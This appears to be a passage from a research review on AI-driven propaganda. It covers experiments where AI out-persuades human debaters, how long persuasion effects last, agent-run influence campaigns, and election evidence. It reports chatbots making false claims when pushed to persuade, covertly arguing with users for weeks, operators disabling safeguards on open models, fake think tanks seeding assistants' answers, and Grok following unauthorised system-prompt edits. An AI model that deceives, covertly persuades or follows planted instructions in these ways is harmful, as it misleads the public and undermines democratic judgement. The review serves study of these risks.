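People can also respond to manipulation by believing too little. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to be able to argue skilfully for almost any claim, and worry that people will protect themselves by distrusting all arguments. If someone hears 100 alarming, well-argued claims in a year, ten of which are true, and rejects them all, they will be right 90% of the time but miss all ten real warnings. Propaganda can therefore do harm without convincing anyone of anything, and an experiment that measured only how many people it converted would not detect this harm.

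The problem would be worse if important discoveries came quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, and that some of the discoveries could require governments to change their plans completely. If the 20th century had happened ten times faster, they point out, the 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought the American government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours.

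MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless expect AI's overall effect on reasoning to be positive. AI can check facts and make forecasts as well as invent arguments, and they assume customers will prefer honest systems. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, are less willing to predict the outcome. They think reliable AI agents could improve collective decisions, but unreliable ones could weaken people's skills and let shared knowledge drift from the truth.

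### Campaigns of doubt about climate change

Climate change is the best historical test of the risk-factor view because the danger was real, scientists had warned about it, and companies with a lot to lose paid for campaigns against action. In one chapter, the historian Benjamin Franta describes three strategies that oil producers and their allies used from the late 1980s: exploiting scientific uncertainty, manipulating economics and promoting false solutions that would let people keep burning fossil fuels.

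Economic arguments against climate policy have received less attention than attacks on climate science. *Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2021) traces a group of consultants whom the petroleum industry hired between the 1990s and the 2010s to estimate the cost of climate policies. Their models inflated the costs and ignored the benefits, and the public often heard the results described as independent research. Franta concludes that this work played a key role in undermining US carbon pricing and US participation in international climate agreements.

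The sociologist Robert Brulle reached similar findings about the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group active in the 1990s, according to Nexus Media News. The coalition spent millions of dollars on public relations that questioned the science and warned of economic ruin. Brulle concludes that it helped keep the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting emissions.

These histories show that the campaigns aimed to delay action and that delay followed. It is harder to say what would have happened without the campaigns. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The coalition had been arguing both points, but senators had their own reasons to care about jobs and foreign competition. As Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate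 policy* points out, a country that cuts emissions pays the cost itself while everyone shares the benefit. That would discourage action even if every voter understood the science.

The most useful number comes from a study of Waxman–Markey, a later American bill that would have capped emissions and let companies trade permits. The House of Representatives passed it in 2009, but it never reached the Senate floor. The economist Ashwin Rode and a co-author used a prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would become law. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* explains that if a company's share price tended to fall when the odds of passage rose, investors expected the bill to hurt that company. The researchers then compared these expected gains and losses with how much each company spent on lobbying.

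Firms expected to gain from the Waxman–Markey climate bill spent more on lobbying than those expected to lose, but the losers' lobbying was more effective. EPIC, Rode's institute in Chicago, reports in *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* that lobbying by both sides reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. The researchers valued the expected climate damage from that 13-point drop at $60 billion. At that rate, going from certain passage to certain failure would have cost about $460 billion, less than a twentieth of the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Cirkovic count as a global catastrophe.

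The estimate also covers only lobbying, which mostly targets politicians, and leaves out campaigns to change what the public believed. Public doubt may have made it easier for senators to side with the lobbyists, but the study does not separate the effect of that doubt from the effect of lobbying. An article in ThePrint cites market research which found that confusing people about the scientific consensus reduced their support for climate policy. This finding links the campaigns to public opinion, but not to any particular law or quantity of emissions. Organised doubt probably contributed to years of delay in the United States, but nobody has shown how much of the delay it caused there, let alone worldwide.

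### What a fifth more risk would mean

A contribution that is hard to see in any one disaster can still be large in total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world faces five independent hazards this century, each with a 2.1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.021)^5 ≈ 10%

Suppose propaganda damages public judgement enough to raise the probability of each of the five hazards by a fifth, to about 2.5%. The total risk then rises to about 12%, and persuasion accounts for the extra two percentage points. Undoing the damage would reduce the total risk by almost as much as eliminating one of the hazards.

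A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, so an added risk of two percentage points represents an average of at least 16 million deaths, which is above the ten-million threshold for a global catastrophe. Persuasion would still be a risk factor, because a virus or a weapon would cause the deaths in every case. If one of these disasters happened, there would be about a five-in-six chance that it would have happened without the propaganda.

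The result depends heavily on assuming that poor judgement makes every hazard worse, but public opinion has little effect on whether a laboratory accidentally leaks a virus. If only two of the five hazards became a fifth more likely, the total would be just under 11%. Mass persuasion can also reduce risks, as when a vaccination campaign succeeds, so it could lower the risk from some hazards overall.

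### Testing a cause that contributes to everything

The claim that propaganda contributes to every disaster could be made to fit any result. A supporter can blame propaganda if a country handles an epidemic badly, and say that public judgement was still good enough if it copes well. Kasirzadeh discusses the related objection that nobody could track so many small disruptions. She replies that the world is this complicated, and proposes that researchers look for critical thresholds and early warning signs and use simulations to study how failures spread. But a simulation needs estimates of how much propaganda reduces trust and how much lost trust slows a response, and both are disputed.

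Better evidence would come from places that received different amounts of propaganda for reasons unrelated to how well they would have handled a disaster. The studies of Rwandan radio and Fox News relied on such differences, which were caused by hills and television schedules. A test of the risk-factor view would need to measure both people's beliefs and the response to a danger, such as how many residents left before a flood. If that view is right, propaganda should do more harm where a response needs wide cooperation, as vaccination does, than where a few specialists can act alone. If both kinds of response were equally poor, weak government would be a more likely explanation than propaganda.

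Forecasts could also help test the risk-factor view. Seger writes that earlier exercises like the 2025 workshop anticipated communication failures during COVID-19 and events resembling the Southport riots. This would be strong evidence only if researchers published their predictions in advance, with probabilities, and counted the failures as well as the successes. Prediction markets could also show whether the odds of a new climate or public-health law fall after a burst of public advertising against it. If the odds repeatedly did not fall, even when the advertising had clearly changed people's opinions, that would be evidence against the risk-factor view.

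## How persuasive AI is in a single conversation

People produced all the propaganda described so far, from RTLM's broadcasts to the tobacco companies' advertisements. In written conversations about political questions, the leading AI systems now shift opinions further than champion debaters do, although most of the shift disappears within months.

### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems from four leading developers with human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The researchers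 did not tell participants whether their partner was human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

The human persuaders had strong incentives. The researchers recruited a random group of online workers and held a four-round tournament among 1,154 others, of whom roughly the best tenth went on to face the AI. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy questions, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The third experiment used a fundraising firm's professional canvassers, who had a median experience of about 10,000 conversations.

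| Human persuaders | Number | Rise in agreement they produced (percentage points) | AI's lead over them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

An average could hide a few very persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments. The best debater's estimated effect was 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI. AI was also better at winning over opponents. Of the people who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

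AI's lead of a few points in text is still some way from superhuman persuasion, which would mean persuading much better than the best humans across several kinds of task. The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or trusted doctor might have done better.

### Speed and volume

AI systems write much faster than people. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies that averaged 54 words, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. The second experiment tested whether this difference in speed explained why the AI was more persuasive, by training the debaters and by slowing the AI down.

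Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance. They trailed the AI by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 points after it, based on the AI's results in the same experiment rather than its average across all experiments.

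The researchers then made the AI write messages of about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one, much as the debaters had. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error under two points.

The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants also thought the restricted AI's arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less from it. They rated it lower on how well it understood them too, but that difference was only about half as large.

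This is good evidence that AI's lead in text comes mostly from how much information it can deliver in a given time. It is less clear why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular reader. Readers may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, which would be closer to manipulation. The chat platform probably exaggerated the AI's advantage somewhat, since it did not let people paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker who could paste in prepared answers would have been faster.

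### What makes a model more persuasive

The AI in these contests was instructed to focus on facts and evidence, a strategy that came from an earlier, larger study. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points. Post-training, the training developers give a model after it has learned from a huge body of text, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

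The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. The most successful method used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would persuade someone most. At each turn, the first model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the second chose one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older version of GPT-4o. Persuasive AI may therefore be available to groups that could not afford to build a leading model.

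Giving the models personal information about the user helped little. People's initial opinions, and in some versions their age, gender and politics, added 0.4 points to the shift in opinion on average and never more than one. Of the eight prompts tested, the one to use facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from psychology and campaigning did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

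### Persuasiveness and accuracy

The models persuaded people by making factual claims, many of which were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the 2025 conversations, using an AI checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

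The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but became no more persuasive. The more likely explanation is that a model pushed to make many claims runs out of reliable ones.

Inaccuracy was not much of a disadvantage for the models either. In the 2026 experiments, participants were almost no more likely to feel that a persuader had lied when more of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. If readers can't tell true claims from false ones, the accuracy of a campaign depends on the people who build and instruct the AI.

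Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether the truth has an advantage when AI argues for or against conspiracy theories. They found that people have no natural resistance to falsehoods from AI, which can mislead them as well as inform them. But large changes of belief were more common when the AI debunked a theory, and when it had promoted one, a later correction could undo the damage. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 nearly always refused to promote them. These safeguards work only if whoever controls the AI wants them, and a propagandist might not.

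### Voters in three elections

Opinions about a famous politician should be harder to move than opinions about an obscure policy. To test this, Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues had voters talk to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to Science in Poland, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. These shifts were small, but about four times as large as the measured effect of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns.

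In Canada, where more than 1,500 voters took part in the week before the election, the effect was nearly three times as large as in the United States. The American effect may have been smaller because few Americans still had an open mind about Trump. The Canadian effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the chatbot from using facts.

Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chatbots were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions. A chatbot could therefore mislead one side's voters more than the other's without anyone intending it. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the results may not carry over to a real campaign.

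Another study supports the comparison with advertising. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on two political issues and found that the models changed attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did.

### From changed minds to action

Propaganda needs people to act, or at least to stop resisting. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can get people to act, using real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation. Across two experiments with a total of 14,779 people, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage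 points in one and 19.7 in the other.

The approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. We would expect them to if AI got people to sign by changing their minds. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, and neither differed detectably from zero. Giving people information about the issue changed attitudes most but increased signing least, by 16.2 points. Letting the model combine every technique increased signing most, by 23.7 points. However, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation, because it had so few conditions and all eight strategies had similar effects on signing.

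Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. This matters for propaganda that incites violence, because an AI system that turned sympathy into action could do harm without converting anybody. Straus thought that RTLM, similarly, mainly emboldened Rwandans who were already hardliners.

In the fourth experiment of the contest between AI and human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human experts were canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, so some kinds of information do seem to move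 people to act.

In an experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*), people chose from five books. If they had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored one, but in one of the AI conditions 61% did. Choosing a book requires no sacrifice, and signing a petition or giving away a few pence requires only a small one, so none of these results shows how persuasive AI would be if it asked people to make a large sacrifice or do something dangerous.

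### How long the effects last

AI may be able to change even stubborn beliefs for a long time. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded with evidence that addressed their particular reasons for believing it. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

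*Science* later published an expression of concern about the article. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explained that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers released corrected data in September 2026, and the reduction is still about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

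Effects on policy opinions fade faster. In the 2025 study of 19 models, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the contest with human experts again after five to ten months, and 2,782 from the first three experiments answered. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

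If a whole population had one such conversation and reacted as these participants did, average agreement would be about two points higher several months later. That could decide a close referendum, but it falls far short of the lasting conversion that a permanent ideology would need. Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer because a good rebuttal removes a specific reason for believing, whereas people keep hearing new arguments about tax or immigration. The studies used different measures, so it is hard to be sure.

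There is also a little evidence on moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot moved people's moral judgements in the direction it argued for, and the difference from a neutral chatbot was still there two weeks later. The experiment had only about 50 participants, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

### Why an earlier review found a tie

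*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The estimated average difference was a fiftieth of a standard deviation (Hedges' *g* = 0.02).

This does not contradict the later contests, because most of the comparisons gave AI little chance to use its speed. Seven of the 12 involved a single written message, often of fewer than 200 words, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were old models even then. A person with time to write 200 words can write as much as the AI, much as the debaters matched the AI when it had to write short messages slowly. In one of the seven studies, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, AI-written messages had about the same effect as messages by ordinary people.

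The studies' results also varied widely around the average. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the differences by the model, the topic and whether the AI could hold a conversation, and estimated that conversations were much more persuasive than single messages. But their analysis deserves little weight, because it fitted five factors to only 12 results and also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4.

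Studies disagree about how much conversation helps. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly better than a generic message. The much larger 2025 study of 19 models found that talking with AI was 41–52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that a 2023 meta-analysis of 121 experiments by Huang and Wang found AI and humans had about equal effects on attitudes and behaviour. That meta-analysis is too old to include today's systems.

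### What paid conversations leave out

Nearly all these experiments paid people for their attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by building a general-purpose chatbot and having 3,160 American voters use it for their own purposes. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

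The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Four in ten people in the eight-week group never came across the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy.

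Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those it reached was about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden arguments were short, with a median of 54 words mentioning basic income per conversation, against 212 in the open one. The comparison also favors the open conversation because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately, whereas many of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the time their effect was measured. A company that argued more forcefully might have had more effect, but users noticed even these restrained attempts. They rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

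Participants also usually heard only one side. In the American election experiment, each chatbot pulled voters towards its own candidate, so a voter who talked to both might have ended up close to where they started. Similarly, corrections can reverse the effect of AI promoting conspiracy theories. One-sided experiments are therefore a better guide to a country where the government controls every chatbot than to one where rival parties each have their own.

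Most of the conversations were about ordinary policy questions, on which many people have no firm view. Researchers could not ethically try to make participants abandon their families, hate a minority or hurt someone. The nearest evidence is an experiment in the opposite direction, published by the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. In it, 1,224 people who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory talked either to an AI system that tried to debunk it or to one of two control versions. The debunking substantially reduced their belief, and people who had disliked Jews came to view them more favourably. Conversation with an AI can therefore change beliefs tied to identity, but the experiment doesn't show that AI could create such hatred as easily as it reduced it, or that new hatred would lead to violence.

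Average effects are also a poor guide to rare, extreme effects. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that RTLM drew less than 1% of Rwanda's population into the genocide. If an AI system moved one person in a hundred towards violence and had no effect on anyone else, the average opinion in an experiment with a few thousand participants would hardly change.

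## How AI changes the cost, reach and control of propaganda

AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce, but propagandists still have to find an audience, unlike researchers, who can pay people to spend 15 minutes with a persuasive chatbot. AI assistants give propagandists a new way to reach the people who already consult them, and whoever runs an assistant can change what all its users hear at once. So far, governments and campaigns have mainly used AI to produce more material for less money, with little visible effect on public opinion.

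### Work that once needed hundreds of staff

An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert campaign to shift opinion, often on behalf of a state. According to Swed and Giemza's *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns*, Russia's operation around the 2016 US presidential election employed hundreds of workers at a "troll farm" in St Petersburg, who ran bots and fake accounts on several social media platforms. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) explains that platforms and researchers could often recognise such accounts by their repetitive posts, but that AI has removed much of this advantage. It cites a study in which AI-written election disinformation passed for real journalism more than half the time.

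AI agents, programs that can operate software and finish tasks on their own, can now run a propaganda operation from start to finish. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, New York Times, 2026) describes how Iran, China and groups in Israel released hundreds of agents onto Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. With very little human help, the agents opened fake accounts, filled them with false posts about politics and coordinated their messages. The campaigns were crude, but they used Chinese models that anyone can download and modify, and in most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards. No company can cut off a propagandist who runs such a model on their own computers, the way OpenAI can by closing a ChatGPT account.

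Schroeder, Cha, Baronchelli and others (*Science*, 2026) describe the combination of agents and language models as a new frontier in information warfare. Older bots mostly repeated a message, but accounts run by language models can each have a different life story and writing style, argue with strangers and back each other up. A single operator can therefore imitate a crowd. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where 58% of voters approve mass deportations after AI-generated mothers, retired soldiers and unemployed factory workers campaign for them across thousands of online forums.

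Altman's story is fiction, but a fake crowd could influence people without convincing anyone by argument. Suppose 100 residents of a town discuss on a local forum whether to expel a minority, and 30 are in favour. If a sponsor adds 100 AI accounts that support expulsion, apparent support rises from 30% to 65% (130 of 200 voices). Some of the 70 real opponents may then keep quiet, as Kuran's Eastern Europeans hid their opposition because they thought they were alone.

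Propagandists also use AI to plan campaigns and write material. Drozdiak's *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the three countries have used ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to plan large campaigns. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine behind their campaign, and that a former editor of Russia's Sputnik news service in Moldova used it to produce articles. *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (Axios, 2025) describes leaked documents suggesting that a Chinese company, GoLaxy, was using AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

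AI has cut the cost of persuading someone much less than the cost of writing them a message. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that AI can persuade a voter for $48–75, compared with $100 by traditional campaign methods. The estimate includes the price of reaching people, which AI does little to reduce. A campaign with $10 million to spend could therefore persuade between about 133,000 and 208,000 people instead of 100,000. That would be an advantage in a close election, but opponents can buy the same tools.

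### Audiences that come to the persuader

An advertisement has to interrupt people, and most ignore it. But people who ask an AI assistant whether a vaccine is safe have already chosen the subject and are waiting for the answer. They may also trust the answer more than a leaflet from a stranger.

Propagandists can influence an AI assistant's answers without controlling the assistant. Many assistants search the web before they answer, so a propagandist can publish material for them to find. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. A voter who would have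 doubted an anonymous video might have believed the same claim from an assistant. Talarico won, but the video may still have lost him votes.

Other sponsors have tried to supply AI assistants with respectable-looking sources. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes how a marketing firm working for Israel's government invented an American think tank, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. In just over a week, the institute published more than 100 reports without named authors, apparently to influence the output of search engines and AI assistants. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) found that language models occasionally link directly to websites and posts from foreign information operations.

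Ordinary politicians are learning to influence AI assistants openly. According to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*, one study advised campaigns to state their candidates' positions more clearly online, because assistants draw on campaign websites and often cite YouTube clips of old interviews. An honest campaign that publishes its policies and a fake think tank both try to influence the assistant, but the fake think tank deceives the assistant and its users about who is speaking.

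AI companions, which people use for friendship or romance, could give a persuader even more time with each person. Barnes thought they might influence opinions as a charismatic spouse does. The nearest experimental test so far, an eight-week study by Velez and colleagues, found very little effect, but it used a general assistant with which users had no emotional bond. A companion that someone loved might be much more persuasive, or it might lose that person's affection by bringing up politics.

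### One change that reaches every user

A newspaper owner who wants a new political line has to get editors and reporters to write it. The owner of an AI assistant can change the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the developer adds to each conversation. The change takes effect for every user within minutes, and few employees need to know.

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, discovered that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A senior figure at xAI said that an employee had added the line without approval. In May, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including some about baseball. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give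 a particular answer on a political topic. In July, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI blamed a software update that had been live for 16 hours and had made the chatbot echo users' extremist posts.

The May incident is the most relevant to propaganda because a single unauthorised change put one political subject into conversations across the platform. The attempt was clumsy, and users noticed almost immediately. They might not have noticed if the change had told the model to mention one more drawback whenever somebody asked about a particular party's policies. No single answer would look odd, and researchers would have to compare thousands to find the pattern.

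An owner's views can also influence an assistant even if nobody instructs it to follow them. After xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users found that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI said the model's reasoning had led it to look for the company's or Musk's views.

A government can go further than any company by setting limits for every assistant in the country. Since 2023, China has required AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Such rules affect what an assistant leaves out as well as what it argues for, and an omission is harder to notice than a false claim.

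### AI in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the US midterm elections of November 2026 spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, according to fact-checkers at Poynter cited in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). This was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 elections. The ratio is so large mainly because the 2024 total was very small, at about $60,000 if calculated from these figures.

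AI-generated advertisements were still a small part of the campaign. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, reported in *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) that total ad spending was over $7 billion by late October, so AI-generated advertisements made up less than 3% of it. The true share is probably higher. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the project finds AI advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and its own monitoring for AI visuals. This method would miss any that looked ordinary and carried no label.

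An NPR report is headlined *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Groups linked to the Republicans made about 90% of the AI advertisements, and their party lost heavily. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had a lot left to try.

Tadepalli (2026) also argues, in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, that if AI advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, the Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is good evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and if the advertisements had gained the Republicans half a point, a four-point error in the other direction would have hidden it. AI also only helped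 to make these advertisements, which were still one-way messages, so we can't infer much from them about what a conversation with AI can do.

Some campaigns did use AI to converse with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that text voters using campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. One candidate who used them, West Virginia Democrat Ace Parsi, described himself as "personally pretty against AI". The chatbots also record what each voter cares about, which campaigns can use to plan later messages, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Some people in the political texting business told NPR they expected the technology to revolutionise campaigns, while others thought that texts were annoying and that AI would not make them less so.

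The best available figure supports the sceptics. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, reports that only 1.7% of the voters targeted by one campaign replied to its chatbot, and that 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is about 170 to 340 people for every 100,000 targeted. These figures come from a single campaign and do not show whether the chatbot persuaded the people who replied.

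### Covert influence operations online

Foreign operations have had more time to experiment, but their early results were poor. Tadepalli points out that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject, from 2024, scored above 2 on a six-point scale for how far an operation had spread. Many of them got no replies from anyone else, so they used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts.

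Tadepalli calls such operations "*hilariously* ineffective" and doubts that fake accounts do any better in arguments over American policy. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chip maker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. Tadepalli suspects that nobody changed their mind after reading a slogan from an unknown account.

That last judgement is based on impression rather than measurement. The operations in OpenAI's first report also came two years before the agent-run campaigns of 2026, so they are weak evidence about what agents might achieve. An operation may not even need followers of its own if an AI assistant repeats its claims, as happened with the video about Talarico.

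### Why the laboratory results have not carried over

In experiments, AI out-argues champion debaters, yet its effect on elections is hard to find. Tadepalli thinks the experiments test persuasion in unusually easy conditions. Participants have agreed to a long conversation, whereas a political canvasser has to interest people before they close the door. Participants also treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default, and their willingness to take part suggests that they do not hold their opinions very strongly.

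Simon agrees that attention is the main obstacle and calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He adds that people who already have a firm view are harder to persuade. The eight-week study by Velez and colleagues supports both points, because lack of exposure explained some, but not all, of its weak result.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, published by the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) suspects that AI is less persuasive than the experiments imply. Persuasion in the broad sense includes building relationships, holding attention, negotiating and inventing an ideology that people want to join, and an experiment with one short conversation tests little of this. Linch guesses that today's systems fall between a typical person and a typical professional across all these skills, basing this more on a general impression that AI has had weak effects in the world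 than on the experiments. Linch also thinks the charity experiment's result is overstated, because the donations were only fractions of a pound.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If attention is the obstacle, AI could become much more influential without getting better at arguing, because millions of people already give their attention to assistants. If AI lacks the wider skills, better models could close the gap, even for campaigns that still have to interrupt people. Or better messages may make little difference to most foreign campaigns. DiResta argues that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of such campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether they influence public opinion.

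### Whether anyone would notice

Published reports describe only the influence operations that somebody caught, which may be the clumsy ones. Fewer people are also looking for them now. The interviewer in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the US government may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor such operations.

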